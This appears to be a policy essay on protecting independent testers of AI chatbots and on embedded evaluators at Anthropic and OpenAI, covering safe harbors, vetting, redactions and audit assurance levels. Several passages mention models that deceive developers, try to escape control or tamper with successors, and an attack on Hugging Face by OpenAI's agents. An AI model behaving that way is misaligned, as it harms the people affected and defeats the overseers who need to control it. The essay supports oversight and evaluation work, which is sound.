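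If she had tested Claude instead, she would have broken several of Anthropic's rules. The programme doesn't cover bad advice to teenagers, and testers must use an email address issued by HackerOne. They must also be testing solely to find a flaw and report it to Anthropic, but she was testing to inform her readers.

HackerOne's template would come closest to protecting her. It doesn't require testers to register, and it covers harmful answers, but she would have to report her findings to the company. The template sets no minimum notice, so a report on the morning of publication might be enough, though the company could argue that this wasn't in good faith.

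A safe harbor could reasonably cover her false name, since she can't do the test without it and uses it only to get forty answers from OpenAI. Publishing without notice is harder to defend, because even a few days' warning would let OpenAI correct a factual error or help a real teenager who was getting the same advice.

Ninety days would be too long, though. That delay makes sense for a flaw like those GAO found, because publishing the method would help someone plan an attack. An article about bad advice to unhappy teenagers gives an attacker almost nothing, and parents would not know about the problem for three months. OpenAI would also have time to correct only the answers she had reported. A better rule would base the delay on how much harm publication could do.

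### Would attackers hide behind it?

Longpre and colleagues say the legal promise protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. This is their reply to critics who might object that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. Someone who used a model to plan a fraud would still be liable, even if she called it research at the time.

This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for accounts, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open may let an attacker continue. Registration reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since fraudsters have already exploited security research programmes at Anthropic. A company could limit the damage by blocking dangerous requests while leaving the account open. Longpre and colleagues accept that others may weigh these risks differently, and call for more evidence.

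Appeals alone would also be hard to manage. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If everyone who typed "I was doing research" got an independent review, the reviewers couldn't keep up. If reviews were limited to people who had registered a plan beforehand, and they filed 1% of appeals, there would be about 22 cases a day, which a small team might handle. Registration also gives reviewers evidence that an attacker can't easily invent after a ban.

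### Who gets through the gate?

Another problem with vetting is that the people doing it may favour researchers they already know. In a talk, also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said researchers without connections to the leading companies were afraid of losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job there. Those researchers would benefit most from a safe harbor, but they are less likely to belong to an approved institution.

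Using universities as gatekeepers makes a company less able to pick its own critics. But Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could work with only a few partners, or leave out the most critical ones. A university that is responsible for every misuse of its API keys also has a reason to turn down risky projects. It might approve a study of political bias and reject a more urgent one on self-harm.

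Longpre and colleagues want NAIRR to help choose the partners, which would include non-profits and foreign universities. That would help academics more than journalists. Opening appeals to everyone or adding press organisations to the list of approved bodies would be fairer to journalists.

### Promises a company can withdraw

A company can change a voluntary promise. X reserves the right to change or end its programme at any time, and Anthropic can also change its rules. Both say they won't apply changes retroactively. At Anthropic, the old rules continue to apply to flaws reported before the change.

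This protects someone who has finished and reported her work. It does less for a researcher three months into a year-long study, because the next month's tests might no longer be covered. She should save a dated copy of the rules and check for changes before each round of testing.

HackerOne makes its promise harder to withdraw. Once a company has adopted the AI version, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, and the company isn't supposed to remove protection from research already done. The company could still ask the staff to switch it off for future research.

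A company's promise gives testers some protection even if the company can withdraw it. If OpenAI publicly authorised a kind of test and later changed its mind, it would struggle to persuade a judge that someone who ran the test while it was authorised was a hacker. A statute would give much firmer protection, because OpenAI couldn't change it after bad publicity.

### The developer still knows who is testing

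Neither promise in the 2024 proposal rules out selective serving, and the requirements for testers can make it easier. Anthropic requires testers in its security programme to add their HackerOne username to the technical header of each request, which helps it investigate their reports. Artificial Analysis lists request headers among the signals that providers mustn't use to single out its tests. There's no sign that Anthropic has misused the usernames, but a developer could treat testers differently with a simple rule based on that header.

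A company could also promise testers the same service as everyone else. To check that promise, a tester would need a second account that the company didn't recognise. Under the 2024 proposal, the company could suspend that account because nobody had registered it.

Registration reveals more than the tester's name. The form that Longpre and colleagues sketch also includes her research focus, the sensitive topics she plans to raise and her timetable. If the reporter filled it in, OpenAI would know that a newspaper was about to test how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in distress, and could improve those answers before her first message.

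A university or press organisation could hold the form instead. It would check the reporter's plan, date it and keep it sealed while she used an ordinary account. If OpenAI suspended the account, the organisation could confirm that it belonged to a vetted tester and that her messages matched the plan, without naming her. Otherwise, OpenAI wouldn't learn of the test until she asked for comment.

The sealed plan would help her get the account back, but it wouldn't stop a filter from closing it after the 25th message, because OpenAI can't exempt an account it doesn't know about. With only forty messages to send, she could accept that risk and start again if she had to. A team that needs to send thousands of alarming prompts would probably keep losing accounts, so it may have to register and accept that the developer knows it is being tested.

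## Do evaluators whom the developer knows need protection too?

If OpenAI closes a reporter's account, she can try to open another, but a team testing an unreleased model can get access only from the developer. The developer can withdraw that access, cut evidence from the team's reports or replace the team with a friendlier one. A false name won't protect evaluators the developer already knows, so they depend on the terms of their contracts.

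Several developers and evaluators made such terms public in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave up the right to block reports by the evaluation group METR, but it can still remove confidential evidence from them. In November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What an ordinary account can't reach

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, thinks that testing a finished model just before release is too late to catch some dangers. A developer may use a model internally long before then, and a badly behaved model could tamper with its successor. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether the developer's monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of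 a danger that final testing couldn't have caught.

Some evaluators need a model without its safeguards. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training to learn what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. A developer has good reason to know who is using such a version.

Evaluators who work with the developer can also get problems fixed sooner. After METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR (2026) published both its original review and an update covering the expected changes, so readers could see how the two reviews differed.

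In exchange, these evaluators give up most of what the reporter is trying to protect. The developer knows their names and what they are investigating, and may see every query they send. It can end their access or not invite them back. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether that was retaliation, because companies often change contractors.

### The rules evaluators have written for themselves

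The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators founded and chaired by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it follows the standard:

- It tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will get, and reports when its access was too limited to judge a risk.
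- It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding.
- It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report.
- It publishes which tests it ran, with what settings and on which version of the model.
- It withholds dangerous details, and states whether leaving them out affects its conclusions.

Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes the model look bad.

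To protect its questions, SecureBio also keeps a holdout set of tasks entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 on the other tasks and 60 out of 100 on an equally hard holdout set. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons, so SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the other tasks had leaked.

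Developers get only summary scores, which makes it harder for them to find and fix the particular tasks their model failed. SecureBio doesn't give them the solutions to its private tests and forbids them from training on any part of its evaluations. But if it sends the holdout questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may still record them, which sealed hardware could prevent.

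Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that AEF-1 is lenient about friends and family, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man evaluates a company that he and his sister founded. She offers him a job there during the evaluation, and he worries that he would lose both the job and future evaluations if his report were critical.

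A stricter rule could deal with the job offer. The worry about future evaluations is harder to remove, because almost every evaluator wants to be invited back. Disclosing this worry would do little to help readers identify which evaluators had softened their findings.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their findings without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI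 Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay could give OpenAI time to fix a dangerous fault before attackers learn of it. But if the delay ran past a model's release, customers would be using the model before they could read about the fault.

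| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, with employee-like access | No veto, but some required redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to escape control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
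| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce employee and any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

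The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, since outsiders can't test those models themselves. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to the committee about redactions. The board may therefore learn of a problem that the public doesn't hear about.

Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

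OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to warn the evaluators about a hidden problem would therefore risk being identified. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

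Apollo's agreement soon led to a public dispute. Apollo had announced that six people would spend four months studying OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. In early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

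Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell which side is right about what OpenAI promised. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights. If an evaluator doesn't have them, a developer can narrow an audit and still mention it in its publicity.

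### What METR could and couldn't publish

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

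The contract allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors could use a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Another expert might have read it differently, and readers can't check METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence.

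Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had warned about this in September. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Outside experts therefore need to see the evidence to develop those methods, and an evaluator's verdict alone won't help them much.

Even so, METR's access let it find something a customer couldn't have. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording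 was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was.

METR later disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

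An earlier review had weaker terms but no redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part. The reviewers made only small changes after the company's feedback and kept all their conclusions. They worked from a single internal report, while METR saw far more confidential material for the November assessment. Deeper access may lead to more redactions even when a company has given up its veto.

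### Who chooses the evaluators?

Developers still decide which evaluators to let in. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks similar ties would disqualify a financial auditor. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

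METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the view that evaluators on good terms with a developer write only favorable reports. But it doesn't show what METR would do if a harsh finding put the relationship at risk, or whether Anthropic would have invited a critic it knew less well.

A company can benefit from choosing its evaluator even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four of five groups each have an 80% chance of finding a particular fault, and the fifth, which uses a weaker method, has a 30% chance. A group picked at random would have a 70% chance of finding the fault. A company that wanted to avoid bad news could cut that chance to 30% by picking the fifth group.

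AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. According to an AI-written summary in DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), the letter also calls for legal protection from retaliation.

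OpenAI uses several groups, but some are closer to it than others. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to check OpenAI's claims.

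Under other proposals, a single company would no longer choose its evaluator or control the evaluator's funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An evaluator paid from the fund wouldn't lose its income by upsetting one developer, though it could still lose access to that developer's models.

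Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### Could an audit catch a company that lies?

Even an independent evaluator can be misled if the developer decides what she sees. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

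Level 1 was the best practice at the time, but it still relied heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for advanced AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company as well as its models.

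Auditors at level 4 could rule out any deception large enough to matter. But levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible, so the proposal calls for research and early trials. For now, even six people with employee-like access have to trust that nobody has hidden an important record or prepared a special model for them.

An accurate audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest automatically monitoring the API's behaviour between audits, with new reviews after major releases or incidents. If the developer could recognise the monitoring requests, it could treat them differently, so some should come from hidden accounts like those Artificial Analysis uses.

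### One chatbot, two tests

Suppose OpenAI announces that ChatGPT offers a helpline in 95% of conversations with teenagers in distress. Evaluators inside the company ask for the test records and find that the figure comes from 1,000 short conversations. OpenAI left out 200 longer ones, in which the chatbot offered a helpline only 70% of the time. Including them would have lowered the figure to 91%. The reporter might have noticed that the chatbot did worse in long conversations, but she couldn't have discovered that OpenAI knew this.

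The evaluators then run their own tests on the model OpenAI has set up for them and confirm the 95% for short conversations. Meanwhile, the reporter sends her forty messages from an ordinary free account, and only 24 of the replies offer a helpline. At a 95% rate, she would have expected 38, and the chance of 24 or fewer would be less than one in a billion.

Her messages might be harder than OpenAI's. After she finishes testing, she can give her messages to the evaluators, who run them on their model and get a helpline in 38 replies. They now have a reason to ask which model answered her. They learn that the free app switches to a smaller model at busy times, and that OpenAI never tested that model with distressed teenagers. Nobody had lied to the evaluators, but they hadn't known to ask about the smaller model.

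She should wait until she has all her answers before contacting the evaluators, because they work on OpenAI's computers and their questions could lead the company to her account. OpenAI could also redact what the evaluators learn about the smaller model, but not her forty messages or the replies, which she already has.

Evaluators with inside access could also help covert testers by checking who had searched the logs. If they could see records of which employees had opened customers' conversations, they could find out whether anyone had looked up the reporter before her article came out. OpenAI's four assessors have announced work on how models behave and how the company monitors them, but none has announced a check of this kind.
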